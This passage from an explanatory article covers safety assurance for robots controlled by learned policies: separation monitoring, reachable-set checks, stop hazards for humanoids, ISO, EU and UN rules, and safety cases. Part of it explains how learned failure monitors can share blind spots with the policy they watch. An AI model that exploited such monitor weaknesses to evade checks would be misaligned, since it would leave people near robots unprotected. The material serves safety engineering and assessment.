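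This simple version also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) instead predict the smallest separation that would occur during a worst-case stop, and include the person's measured acceleration. Standard monitors assume that people walk at a constant speed. Over half a second, someone who speeds up at 2 metres per second squared gets 0.25 metres further than that assumption implies, and someone who slows down at the same rate falls 0.25 metres short, which can make the robot stop unnecessarily. In tests with a UR10e industrial arm, the average deviation from the planned path was 63% lower with the better of their two designs than with the other. This figure is not a comparison with a standard industrial monitor.

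Other robots compute reachable sets while they run. Before the arm moves, a program computes all the space the arm could sweep through before the next check and during a stop afterwards, and all the space a person could reach in that time. If the two regions overlap, the robot executes the stop it verified in the previous round. The program starts again from fresh measurements each time, so its over-approximation has little time to grow, which is a large advantage over the offline proofs. Checking more often also reduces the distance the program must allow for a person walking, from 1.6 metres (one second of walking) with one check per half-second chunk to 0.83 metres with a check every 0.02 seconds. But the program can't compute a region for a person the sensors have missed.

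When the shield overrides a command, the robot may end up in a position that never occurred in the training data, where the policy can be less reliable and its next commands are harder to predict. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on those commands, but the robot may never finish the table.

All these designs also require that a program can express the hazard in terms of positions and speeds. None of them would stop the robot from throwing a diner's phone in the trash, or from closing a laptop on a pair of scissors, as a robot did in Google's tests. For hazards like these, the assessor still has to predict what the policy will do.

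### When stopping is the danger

So far the safe response has been to stop, but some robots can't stop safely. An arm that has trapped a hand against the table keeps it trapped if it freezes. A walking humanoid needs power to stay upright, so if one 1.7 metres tall loses power, it can fall on anyone within about 1.7 metres of its feet. That is further than the 1.1 metres the canteen robot needs.

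The robot could sit down before switching off, but if that takes two seconds, a person can walk 3.2 metres in the meantime. Sitting down also requires working motors, sensors and balance software, and the robot may be stopping because one of these has a fault. In a Simplex design, the backup would have to be a balance controller, which is much harder to verify than a brake.

Cars have a similar problem, since a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers others. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, therefore requires the car to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre when a driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, and the car must be able to change lanes as part of it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, the standard appeared on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

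### What current rules require

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the revision with the 2011 edition. The 2025 edition incorporates much of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that set limits on force, pressure and speed for robots working beside people. It also requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The safety functions the paper describes, such as a monitored standstill, don't depend on predicting what the robot's task program will do.

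The canteen robot falls outside this standard because the new edition of the standard's first part excludes consumer products, applications with mobile platforms and service robots that interact with the public. An assessor could still use the standard's methods, but could not claim that the robot complies with it.

The law applies more widely. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, applies from 20 January 2027 and contains several requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

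- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in foreseeable ways.
- The control system must not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- The machine must record data on safety-related decisions by its safety software, and the manufacturer must be able to produce them for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they understand.

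A barrier function can enforce the limit on movement space, but it's much harder to show that a robot never goes beyond its task. If its task is to remove trash, throwing away a phone is probably a breach, but no sensor measures the difference directly. The duty to communicate also has a gap, because the regulation's definition of an operator covers people who install, run, clean or repair the machine, but not the diner.

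It is also unclear which robots count as self-evolving. Neither the regulation's main list of 38 definitions nor the shorter list that defines an operator includes the term. A policy that keeps learning in the canteen presumably qualifies, but lawyers could argue either way about a policy whose weights stay fixed until the next update. The answer matters most for safety functions, because a self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform one needs a special conformity assessment. A learned failure monitor might need this assessment if the manufacturer relied on it to protect people, whereas a conventional laser scanner would not need it on that ground.

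The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The law (Council of the EU, 2026) moves most regulation of AI in machinery from the AI Act to the machinery rules. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. The law mentions "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the AI Act's requirements address.

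No ISO standard for humanoids is in force yet. MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, an excerpt from the proposal for one, explains that existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover machines that have to balance actively. ISO lists the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft, an early stage. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* gives a three-year timetable that began in July 2025, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A humanoid in a canteen would need a different standard, such as ISO 13482 for service robots.

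China is also at the planning stage. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the industry ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including mechanical and electrical safety. A planned standard on ethical design would require the robot to ask the user for active confirmation before intimate physical contact.

Rules for automated driving are further along, and they come closest to regulating prediction itself. A UN forum adopted two sets of rules on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Each country decides how to put one of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, into national law. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the other, UN Regulation No. 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object within six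 months, so it can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027.

Driverless vehicles must meet the standard of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global regulation. Instead, the manufacturer has to define the roads, weather, traffic and other conditions in which the car will operate, and argue that it poses no unreasonable risk in them. Regulators may examine the manufacturer's simulations and demand further tests. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor it and report safety-relevant events.

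This approach does not require hundreds of millions of test miles before the first sale, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever reviews the argument.

### Building a safety case

The UN rules require a safety case, which is a structured set of claims with the reasoning and evidence behind each. The manufacturer must therefore say exactly which prediction supports which claim. Part of a case for the canteen robot might look like this.

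| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops within 0.5 seconds | braking tests at every permitted speed and load | worn brakes, a heavier bin |
| The robot detects anyone within 1.22 metres | sensor tests with people standing, sitting and reaching | a tray that blocks the sensor |
| The policy cannot delay the stop | analysis of the stop program, tests with deliberate faults | a processor that both of them use |
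| The robot rarely drops a glass | real runs, simulated runs, a failure monitor | new crockery, a software update |
| The robot leaves belongings alone | staged tests with phones, keys and bags | an object that nobody thought to stage |

An assessor can check the first three claims without predicting what the policy will do, using short tests and, for the stop program, perhaps a proof. Predicting the policy's behaviour matters for the last two claims, where the evidence is statistical and is no longer valid once the policy or the crockery changes.

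A rough calculation shows why the assessor should want the protection against serious injury to come from the first three. Suppose that, without safeguards, the policy would hit a diner at one table in a thousand, which is one hit every ten days at 100 tables a day. A monitor that caught 63% of the hits in time, the share of failures that VFD caught in its tests, would reduce this to one every 27 days. A protective stop that failed once in 10,000 demands would reduce it to one about every 270 years.

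If the monitor and the stop fail independently, multiplying the two figures gives a rate of one hit in 740 years with both in place. But if both use the same camera and a tray blocks it, they fail together and the monitor adds no protection.

A monitor can also share weaknesses with the policy it watches. FIPER uses the policy's own image encoder, and SAFE reads the policy's activations. If most hits occur because the encoder doesn't register a bare forearm on a wooden table, the monitor has no information about the forearm either. It could then miss nearly all of these hits and still catch 63% of failures overall. The laser scanner doesn't use the encoder, so it is a better safeguard here, even if it is less sophisticated.

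### Evidence with a common blind spot

The same mistake can affect the evidence in the safety case. Suppose three assessments of a robot, by simulation, real trials and a search for dangerous scenes, would each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If they were independent, all three would miss it only once in a thousand cases. But suppose the same team chose the scenes for all three, with an 8% chance of leaving out the one situation that reveals the flaw, such as a child reaching under the arm. All three would then miss the flaw about 8% of the time, so the second and third assessments would add very little.

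If the assessor initially gives the flaw a probability of 20%, and a sound robot always passes, three passes reduce that probability to 0.025%, assuming independence. With the common blind spot, they reduce it only to about 2%, nearly eighty times as high.

Several methods in this field share data or components in this way. Engineers may train a world model on the same demonstrations as the policy, so simulated runs and real behaviour can look consistent because neither has involved a child. A conformal threshold and a long run of successful tests may come from the same quiet weeks in one canteen. A proof also depends on the tests if the engineers used them to estimate the braking rate in its formula.

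An assessor can check whether pieces of evidence share a weakness by tracing each one back to its data, sensors, software and authors, and asking which single error would invalidate several at once. Adding a different kind of evidence is then more useful than adding more of the same kind. For example, an outside team that stages ten lunches with children at the table could reveal more than another 10,000 simulated runs with adults.

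Records from normal operation can also contradict the safety case before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the manufacturer predicted one protective stop per 200 tables and the log records one per 50. No diner has been hurt, but the robot is getting close to people four times as often as predicted, and the manufacturer should find out why before the next update.
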